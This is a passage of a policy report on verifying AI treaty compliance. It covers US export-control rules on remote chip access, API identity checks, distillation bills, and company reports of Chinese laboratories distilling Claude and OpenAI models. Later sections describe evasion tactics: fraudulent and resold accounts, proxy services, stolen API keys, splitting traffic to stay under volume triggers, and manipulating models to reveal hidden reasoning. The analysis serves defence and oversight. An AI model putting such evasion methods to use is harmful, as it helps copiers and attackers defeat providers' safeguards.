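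Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it, including the control on weights.

In January 2026 Commerce made customer checks a condition of some AI chip sales to China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can get a licence for certain AI chips only if shipments to China and Macau don't exceed half of the product's US sales and a laboratory in the United States tests samples. According to the Federal Register, the final recipient must also "employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Exporters must also give Commerce a list of the intended remote users connected with China, Russia and six other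 places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

Such a list is closer to a customer report than anything in the November rule, but it would give an inspector only what the buyer told the seller before delivery. The company running the checks is in China, and the Chinese government may not want it to share the results with the US government.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce regulate remote access directly, but it does not appear to have become law by December 2026. The Act would still matter because the new rule applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have covered a data centre in Virginia but not a separate subsidiary that owned one in Malaysia.

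### What data centres must find out, and who sees it

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. Commerce's explanation gives no fixed list of facts to collect, whereas the Customer Identification Program would have set one. In practice, an operator has to establish where a large customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing the customer can use. An operator relying on the recommender exception also needs some evidence of what the chips are for. When Commerce issued guidance on chip sales in May 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advised exporters to identify a buyer's parent and headquarters before shipment.

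The operator's file would therefore contain company registrations, ownership charts, contracts and hardware allocations. The export regulations' general recordkeeping provisions require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them when Commerce asks, but not every cloud bill is such a record. A data centre in Finland that rents 20,000 chips to a German company must satisfy itself that the customer is German, but the licensing control gives it no reason to record when a training run began or how many operations it took.

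The new test for a parent company is more useful to a treaty inspector than the ownership test in the 2024 proposal, which could miss a ministry. The new test identifies a country, which is usually what an inspector wants to know. It would not expose a government that worked through a front company with a nominal owner in Dubai.

Most of these files stay with the operator. Commerce receives information when somebody applies for a licence, and it can ask for records during an investigation. It also receives some reports under a separate part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce thinks diversion is especially likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files the necessary reports. These reports cover shipments and do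 not give Commerce a regular list of a data centre's cloud customers.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, keeps licensing information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Commerce might therefore be able to share some records with an international body, but a verification body could hardly depend on this because the decision would rest with one American official.

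Foreign law may stop the operator from collecting the records. Parker Poe (2026) warns that EU data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit obtaining the ownership data required by a different Commerce rule, which covers companies affiliated with sanctioned firms. The same conflict could arise here. Corporate ownership records are less sensitive than a customer's prompts, but they usually name individuals.

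### Licences compared with reports

A licence requirement blocks a transaction until the government approves it, while a reporting duty lets the transaction proceed but requires the provider to tell the government about it. Licensing is better for denying someone computing power, because the government can refuse before the customer has trained anything. It can also approve the transaction with conditions, which may include reports. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had 15 days to report a training run, so Commerce might have learned of the run after it had begun.

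But licensing can leave the government with less information. If a data centre expects a refusal, or doesn't want to wait, it will turn the Chinese customer away without applying. Commerce then has no record of the enquiry and does not know where the customer went next. Egan and Heim had opposed a blanket ban partly because a provider can withdraw cloud access at any time. If the customer moves to chips beyond American control, the provider can no longer cut off its access or keep records of its use.

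An inspector would also struggle to interpret a missing licence. It could mean that the data centre has no Chinese customers, that its Chinese customers are all below the threshold, that they run recommender systems, or that the operator is breaking the law. A duty to declare every large rental would remove most of this ambiguity.

### The case for the rule and the objections

Commerce mainly argues that it is inconsistent to require a licence to sell a Chinese company 10,000 chips but not to let the company use the same chips remotely in Malaysia. It adds that models trained or run on the chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Foreign operators also have a strong reason to comply with the rule, since they depend on American technology for their next generation of machines. The 2024 proposal could apply to a foreign reseller only through its American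 supplier.

The rule is narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule in some respects. It does not require a licence for every country, exempts a large class of commercial work, and does not automatically refuse applications. An operator can apply the threshold using its own hardware records, which addresses the complaint that the 2024 proposal set no numerical threshold.

Critics can fairly object that 760 H100s is a low threshold for a rule aimed at advanced models. Ordinary business software that does not qualify as a recommender system may exceed it. The rule also overrides the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into its own equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that operators with many sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would lose some of the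 efficiency of sharing machines.

Other governments may object to how Commerce plans to enforce the rule. The department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under US export controls. This may secure cooperation from countries that need American chips, but threats from one government are a poor basis for a reporting system that all participating governments are supposed to share.

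### From a national control to a treaty duty

The first difficulty in using this rule for a treaty is that it depends on the customer's nationality. If a Chinese company and an American company rent the same number of chips for the same training run, only the Chinese company needs a licence. That suits export controls, which are meant to preserve an advantage over rivals, but under a treaty that limited training, either run could be a violation. China would have no reason to accept a duty that exposed its companies but not American ones, particularly if the files went to the US government. A treaty would also have to cover American laboratories that train in their own data centres, which need no licence under this rule.

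Deleting the list of countries would make the duty neutral, but it would also greatly expand it to cover every customer above about 760 H100s, including many not working on frontier models. A treaty could raise the threshold to, say, 3,300 H100s, a tenth of what a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations requires. To complete such a run without being declared, a laboratory would still need at least ten unlinked sites, or about two and a half years at one. Negotiators would have to weigh the number of innocent customers declared against the ease of splitting a run.

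Some parts of the rule could survive the change. TPP gives companies in different countries a common unit, although a treaty would have to add time to it. The provisions on linked data centres, changes of use and finding the ultimate parent would be useful whoever the customer was. Commerce's export control office also has experience with a treaty that applies to American industry, because it administers the US regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The new rule lacks a duty to report on every customer and a recipient that all the parties trust.

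## Identity checks for users of model APIs

The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule both deal with hardware, and neither would require an AI company to identify the customers of an ordinary model API. These companies learn about their customers mostly through voluntary checks. They run them partly for commercial reasons, since a check that keeps out hackers can also make it harder for competitors to copy a model.

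### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API to verify themselves in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), verification unlocked advanced models and required a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API. By autumn 2026 the company had two checks, which it could require separately or together.

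OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check. The business check covers the organisation's legal name, address, and activities or intended use of the service. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for the organisation, and it may compare the answers with public records. The identity check covers one individual, who must photograph an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI does not accept scans or digital ID cards. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, so a person cannot use one passport to open many verified accounts.

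OpenAI's instructions do not name the models that require verification. Customers learn from a prompt in their account whether they need it. Those who fail keep the access they already have, so OpenAI goes on serving some organisations whose identity it has not established. It also occasionally asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

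The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to identify beneficial owners, but the instructions do not mention them. The person who shows a passport might be a junior employee, and an inspector would learn little from that person's name about who is paying. A company registration number is more useful, because in some countries an inspector can use it to look up the directors and owners.

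Honest foreign customers can fail these checks too. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese when the account was in English. The system reported a mismatch, and the developer could not try again with a passport. It is unclear from one complaint how often this happens. But OpenAI does not allow manual overrides, and a treaty that made such checks compulsory would need to include a way to appeal.

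### Anthropic's ownership rule and vetted access

Anthropic does not offer its models in China and certain other "unsupported regions", but Chinese companies had been using them through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from an unsupported region through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The rule covers Anthropic's services in general rather than particular models.

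The announcement does not explain how Anthropic finds out who owns a customer or how it counts indirect ownership. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36% of the start-up. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so the broader wording about control would probably cover the start-up.

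Like the November 2026 rule, this test is meant to identify a country rather than an individual. But the customers who most interest an inspector have a reason to lie if they are banned. A Chinese laboratory that could buy access under its own name might leave an accurate record. Once Anthropic bars it, the laboratory can only get access through a front company or someone else's account, so the record is false.

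Sorting customers by nationality has also proved difficult. When a US export control directive restricted foreign nationals' access to two models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic places extra requirements on customers who want help with computer security. Its ordinary models block most such work because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026), a newsletter article, describes how the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. Organisations apply for one of three tiers of access, and Anthropic verifies every applicant. Those admitted must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. A month earlier, the company had dropped a general retention requirement for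 users of its most capable models.

Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government", so the government apparently learns who some of the customers are. This collaboration concerns whom to admit, however, and does not amount to regular reporting on what those customers do afterwards.

### Customers who come through another company

Many businesses use a model through a cloud platform or reseller, which normally opens the account and sends the bill. The model's developer then depends on the platform's or reseller's identity checks. OpenAI's instructions include no procedure for these customers. OpenAI does warn that approval for one "access path" does not necessarily activate another, so a business verified by OpenAI cannot assume that its approval also applies on a cloud platform.

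Anthropic's ownership rule appears to cover indirect access as well as direct customers, and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. But to apply the rule to a reseller's customers, Anthropic would still need to find out who they are.

Contracts pass some of the responsibility to customers. By 2024, Anthropic's terms allowed business customers and their users to use the service only in supported countries. The terms also barred customers from training competing models without permission, or helping anyone else to do so. If a reseller breaks such a contract, Anthropic can close the reseller's account but may not be able to identify the people who were using it.

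An attack on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 suggests that the regional restrictions can be evaded. According to Avis, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool together with commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, thinks with moderate confidence that he may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong. If so, he used an American service in a country where Anthropic does not offer it. CrowdStrike traced him through files he had left open on the internet, and Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better. That may be true of a careless hacker, but investigators cannot expect a government laboratory to make the same mistake.

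### What Congress has considered

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said Chinese AI companies were using distillation against leading US models. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that copying had helped narrow the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Forum's members would benefit from protection against copying, but if he is even roughly right, a treaty that limits only training from scratch would leave a large gap.

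The most developed proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 later that month (The Lobby, 2026). It had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

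The bill, as introduced, does not require AI companies to identify their customers or report anything to the government. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the copier also evaded access controls, used false credentials or broke terms of service that forbid such copying. The bill lists evading an identity check as one way of evading access controls, so a foreign laboratory that copied a model by getting around such a check could face US sanctions.

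The Secretary of State would have 180 days to assess which foreign organisations were carrying out such attacks or selling accounts for them, and to identify any government agencies in China, Russia or other designated countries that had helped. A treaty inspector would want to know about that government help. Commerce would set up a channel for AI companies to share information voluntarily and confidentially. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and officials would consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

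A verification body could read the published list, but the bill would not give it access to the evidence. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but warns that the list would probably rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. These summaries would matter even more under a treaty, where a government might be accused by one of its competitors.

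Maldonado also objects that the definition relies heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A treaty would have another problem, because the bill excludes any copying that the model's owner permits. An American company could therefore legally sell a foreign government the right to distil its model. If the treaty aimed to limit who has powerful models, it would have to require that such sales be reported too.

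In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder bill. It would direct NIST to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing such attacks from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also create a roundtable of government and industry to develop voluntary standards for AI in cyber defence. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions no duty to identify customers or report them. NIST could recommend identity checks, but companies would not have to follow the recommendation.

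The title of the Harrigan and Whitesides bill is uncertain. Johnson calls it the AI Cyber Defense Act, but the draft's file is named "NIST Defensive AI Standards Act". According to Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, Josh Gottheimer had introduced a different AI Cyber Defense Act in September to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to leading models. The Harrigan and Whitesides bill does not appear to have become law by December.

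On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, announced as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It mainly concerns American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese models with public weights. It also notes federal findings that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise a user's location, to collect answers from American models. The longest of its five groups of recommendations is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". None of the headings mentions customer identification, and a committee report cannot impose a duty on companies.

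Antitrust law makes AI companies hesitate to share information about attackers. A July 2026 bill would give them an affirmative defence, an argument that can defeat a lawsuit even if the facts alleged are true, according to Senator Schiff's office's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The defence would cover good-faith cooperation solely to address certain AI security risks, including distillation. Companies could share information through the Frontier Model Forum or government bodies, according to Representative Whitesides's office. The bill would permit sharing without requiring it. It would also leave open what privacy law allows, a question that the White House's policy memorandum on distillation had not settled, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

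### Why the cloud rules do not transfer unchanged

A cloud provider looking for possible frontier training runs can start with the few customers who rent thousands of chips, but a model API can have a very large number of customers, many of whom spend almost nothing. The Commerce Department estimated that checking one cloud customer would cost about $39. A developer who spends $10 a month on an API would take almost four months to bring in that much revenue, even before computing costs. Automated checks should cost less, but they still deter people who only want to try something out, and a company that collects passports has to protect the passport data.

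Request volume is also a poor guide to what an API customer is doing. A retailer's chatbot that has 50,000 conversations a day, each needing four requests to the model, sends six million requests a month. A laboratory collecting 12 million answers over three months to copy the model sends only four million a month, so a check based on volume would flag the retailer first. With rented chips, if a customer's total computing use is low enough, the customer could not have trained a very large model from scratch. No comparable calculation shows that an API customer has too few answers to copy something useful, because that depends on which answers they are and how good the customer's own model already is.

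To tell the two customers apart, the provider has to look at their requests. The retailer's are mostly about deliveries and refunds, while the laboratory's might consist of thousands of carefully varied programming problems. API requests may contain medical questions, unpublished research or a company's source code, unlike records of chips and hours. Avis cites a researcher who worries that nobody can catch the more sophisticated copying campaigns without violating everyone's privacy.

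Companies could also use confidentiality as an excuse not to report. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that concerns about intellectual property must not justify withholding information that could help governments and the public understand AI's risks. This suggests that treaty reports should separate a company's account of suspicious conduct from the customer's prompts. The account might give the number of requests, their dates and their general subject.

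Finally, one account may serve thousands of people. Suppose a Brazilian company builds a tutoring service on an American model and has 50,000 pupils. The AI company can verify the tutoring company without learning any pupil's name. One of the pupils might be a copier, or the whole service might be a front that mixes a laboratory's requests with real homework. The 2024 proposal addressed a similar problem by requiring foreign resellers to identify their own customers. Applied to model APIs, that approach would require every tutoring app and online shop with a chatbot to check its users' identities.

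### Checking only the largest or most sensitive customers

These costs are the main argument for exempting ordinary customers from ownership checks. A provider could ask most people for only a card and an email address, and check ownership only for customers who send very large numbers of requests or want the most capable models. As with Egan and Heim's high threshold for the cloud, the customers checked would mostly be businesses that could handle the extra work. Toner warned in testimony that some measures against distillation could make US companies less competitive, which indirectly supports the argument.

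Customers can avoid identity checks that apply only above a usage limit by splitting their use among accounts. If a provider checks anyone who sends more than 100,000 requests a month, a laboratory that needs four million can avoid the check with 40 accounts. If the provider lowers the limit to 10,000, the laboratory needs 400 accounts, and the provider has to check many more innocent customers. Copiers already work on this scale. Johnson reports that their campaigns use hundreds of disposable and resold accounts, and sometimes millions of prompts. Chan, who studies China's technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented campaigns that used distributed networks of accounts to hide their origin.

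Verifying every account would make splitting harder but would not stop it. If each account needs a different person with a real ID, the laboratory has to recruit or pay 400 people. At a guess of $500 each, this would cost $200,000, which a government-backed laboratory could easily afford. If the provider closes some accounts, the laboratory can buy more.

The provider's best response is probably to look for accounts that behave alike. H.R. 8283 lists evidence that might reveal a copier's purpose, including the timing and structure of requests, a concentration on particular capabilities, and coordination between accounts. It also lists a match between the requests and another model's development schedule, which a provider could seldom establish from its own records. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*, Chan compares the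 task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thinks that sharing information between laboratories could help. Without that sharing, a copier could spread requests across several developers' models, and each developer would see only some of them.

Splitting requests among accounts is much less useful for evading a check based on a model's capability. If customers must verify their identity before their first request to a particular model, using 40 accounts means passing 40 checks. Anthropic's cyber program works this way, and so does OpenAI's verification where it controls access to a model. Capability-based checks look like the better starting point for a treaty, provided they cover the models worth copying. A copier would then need convincing false identities or a verified business willing to share its access.

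API identity checks cannot protect a capability that is also available in a downloadable model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately and train another model on its answers without opening an account. The House committees' joint report cites an American developer's account that a Chinese model with downloadable weights could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that was too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

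## Anthropic's February 2026 report on distillation by Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic was writing for the public and American policymakers, but an inspector investigating distillation would want much the same information from a provider: who the customers were, how much they collected and how the provider knows.

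### The findings and the evidence

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany each prompt). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
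| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it released none of the underlying records. It gave no IP addresses, payment details or account names, and did not name the researchers or the companies that had corroborated its findings. It also left out the dates of the campaigns and the number of accounts behind each one, except to say that Moonshot had used "hundreds". No outsider could repeat any of the three attributions from the published text.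 Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a copier that learns how it was detected will change its methods, but inspectors could receive the records in confidence.

In treaty terms, Anthropic's February report was a suspicion report, and a laboratory's absence from it is only weak evidence that the laboratory did not distill Claude. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September, StepFun, another Chinese developer, copied several Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic did not name StepFun in February or in the longer list it published in September. Either Anthropic missed the campaign, or it knew and chose not to publish, or the agencies are wrong.

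### Why one account's volume is a poor trigger

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which an ordinary developer could easily reach. If a provider had to report every account with more than 10,000 exchanges, at most 1,600 of these accounts could have exceeded the threshold, since 1,600 × 10,000 is 16 million. At least 93% of the accounts would not have been reported under that rule.

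The share of traffic the rule would miss depends on how evenly the operators spread it across accounts, which Anthropic did not disclose. If they spread it evenly, the rule would miss all of it. Moonshot's accounts must have been busier than most. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, though that is still well under the limit.

Later disclosures include the dates needed to calculate daily rates. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accused seven Chinese laboratories. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the lower of the two Alibaba rates from an earlier accusation by Anthropic. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes the campaign against OpenAI in the last row.

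| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or prompts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Alibaba, earlier accusation | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 6 weeks | About 27 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 2 |

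A trigger of 100 exchanges a day would probably have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak. It would have missed the average account in every other row, and it would also flag a busy programmer or a shop's chatbot.

The Alibaba figures also show why a treaty would have to fix the reporting period. In September, Anthropic reported over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, more than five times the earlier figure. The two totals may well be consistent, but Anthropic did not explain how they relate.

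### Linking the accounts

Providers find these campaigns by linking accounts. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have a common owner. A third may connect from the same network address as one of them and send nearly identical prompts at the same times. Any single link can mislead, because many unrelated people share a network address and developers copy popular prompts from each other. Coincidence is much less likely to explain several links together.

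Anthropic illustrates this with a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Linking accounts also makes a volume threshold workable. If a provider could sort the 24,000 accounts into 48 groups of 500, the average group would have sent about 333,000 exchanges. A duty to report any linked group above 100,000 exchanges would cover the average group, although a limit of 10,000 for single accounts might cover none of them. The November 2026 chip rule counts linked data centres together for a similar reason. But linking accounts is partly a matter of judgement, unlike linking data centres, where an inspector can trace a cable. Two competent providers could form different groups from the same traffic,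 so a treaty body would need to know each provider's method.

### The customer behind the reseller

Linked accounts often trace back to a reseller rather than a laboratory. The laboratories generally reached Claude through proxy services that sell access in countries Anthropic does not serve. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In its September report, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An inspector with a complete and accurate list of those accounts would still not know which laboratory sent which requests.

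Identity documents alone would not have revealed the customer either. The proxy services used false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to an account. When a key is stolen, the provider may hold genuine documents from a company that knows nothing about the copying. Anthropic says MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. Such a company could submit valid registration documents. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it could do without an account.

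Anthropic used metadata to trace the accounts to the laboratories. A provider that deletes everything after answering a request may therefore be unable to identify who was behind a campaign. Identity documents are still useful as a second step, because when Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require an identity check and ban anyone who fails.

Tracing requests this way can expose people who have nothing to do with the copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Anthropic therefore saw surveillance data uploaded by a user probably linked to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. It described both cases publicly without naming the users. A treaty report that included prompts could also expose other governments' secrets.

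### Four claims that need different evidence

Anthropic said the accounts were fraudulent. A provider can usually establish this itself, because it learns when a card is stolen or when a customer connects from a banned country. An inspector could check the claim by examining a random sample of the accounts. The claim is credible, but "fraudulent" may cover both the crime of using a stolen card and conduct that may only break Anthropic's terms, such as when a programmer in Shanghai pays honestly through a reseller. Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts were of each kind.

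**The accounts were coordinated.** This claim is the best supported of the four, because Anthropic described specific patterns that are unlikely to occur by chance. But it gave the most detail about DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. A reseller that spreads paying customers over thousands of accounts would also produce shared payments and synchronised traffic. Lawfare, a national security publication, calls the logs that feed distillation a "happy by-product" of this grey market. Coordination alone therefore does not show that anyone set up the accounts to copy Claude.

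**A named laboratory controlled them.** Metadata that leads to a laboratory's own researchers would be strong evidence, but no outsider has been able to examine it. Staff may also use Claude for ordinary programming, so a link to a person is not enough without evidence of what that person was collecting. Other sources support the claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the same three companies, and their full list differs enough from Anthropic's to suggest that they had their own information. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, according to Just Security. An outsider can reasonably think the claim is probably true, but cannot verify it.

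The agencies' advisory is not fully reliable, because its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have merged two periods by mistake. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, although OpenAI lets anyone download it. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but an inspector would want to check both against the original records.

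The public evidence does not support the claim that the Chinese state directed the copying. Anthropic did not allege this in February. It warned that foreign laboratories could later pass copied capabilities to armies and intelligence services. The agencies write that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but awareness does not establish that the government ordered it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described an April White House memo as alleging a deliberate campaign by China, but the passage it quotes refers to "coordinated campaigns" and does not mention an order from Beijing. The US government may know more than it has published, since the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee has a classified annex.

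Treaties bind states, so this gap could defeat a complaint. A treaty could reduce the problem by making each government responsible for preventing large-scale copying by companies on its territory. An inspector would then have to show that a laboratory in the country controlled the accounts, but not that an official gave the order.

### Reactions and the charge of self-interest

The three companies do not appear to have publicly answered the February accusations. Moonshot did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on a later accusation. On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US government's allegations, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

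Many Western commentators were unsympathetic too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that they pointed to Anthropic's own conduct. In September 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. That conduct may make Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, but it isn't evidence about who controlled the accounts.

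Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason for caution. It competes with the companies it accused, and it wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. In the same post, Anthropic argued that people had wrongly taken the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as proof that export controls were failing, when much of that progress depended on copying. The accusation therefore helped its business and its lobbying. Anthropic also had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies when Lichtenberg wrote, so no court had tested the evidence.

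Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* treats disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as evidence of systematic campaigns. Similar reports from three companies make it less likely that one of them invented its account. But all three sell models that copying undercuts, and the US government, which supports them, is competing with China in technology. An accused state could fairly ask for someone other than the companies or the US government to examine the records.

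### What the companies disclosed later in 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data that copiers harvested by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the fragments of text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The figure does not show that copiers collected fewer ordinary answers, and it presumably excludes any copier that Anthropic failed to detect.

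Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic limited use by suspicious accounts, banned tens of thousands of them and built a two-stage detector. Anthropic puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, though the number of innocent customers affected depends on how many requests or accounts it screens. Anthropic acknowledged that the defences reduced its revenue, took engineering time and could disrupt legitimate users. One defence restricts how API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, although Anthropic concedes in its help page *Preserved thinking* that such editing also has legitimate uses.

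These defences may push copiers elsewhere. In September Anthropic reported that Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, had given up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic said Zhipu turned instead to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, which Zhipu thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. This gives some support to basing customer checks on the capability of the model requested, although a copier who had passed the checks might be hard to notice.

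OpenAI has published less about attribution. Its 30 September post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning by manipulating the models into revealing it, not by breaking into OpenAI's databases. Johnson reports that the number of suspicious users grew from 4,000 on 24 and 25 July to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, without citing technical evidence, and said it did not know whether all the activity was related. Outside researchers had reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, which supports its account of the method but not of who was responsible.

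In November OpenAI followed with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes its defences against single requests and whole campaigns. OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about the post. OpenAI had also trained two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on summaries and final answers. The copy trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. A treaty report should therefore distinguish reasoning from ordinary answers, because a small amount of reasoning may be worth more than a large amount of ordinary answers.

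Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract reasoning from its Gemini models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That is far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but the totals are hard to compare because each company decides for itself what counts as part of a campaign, and none has published a common definition.

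### Who receives the findings

The companies already share some of what they find. In February Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". Such indicators might include network addresses or payment details shared by a group of accounts, which another provider could use to search for the same group. OpenAI gave information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and, according to Johnson, warned that other companies' models had the same weakness. OpenAI declined to tell reporters more "for security reasons".

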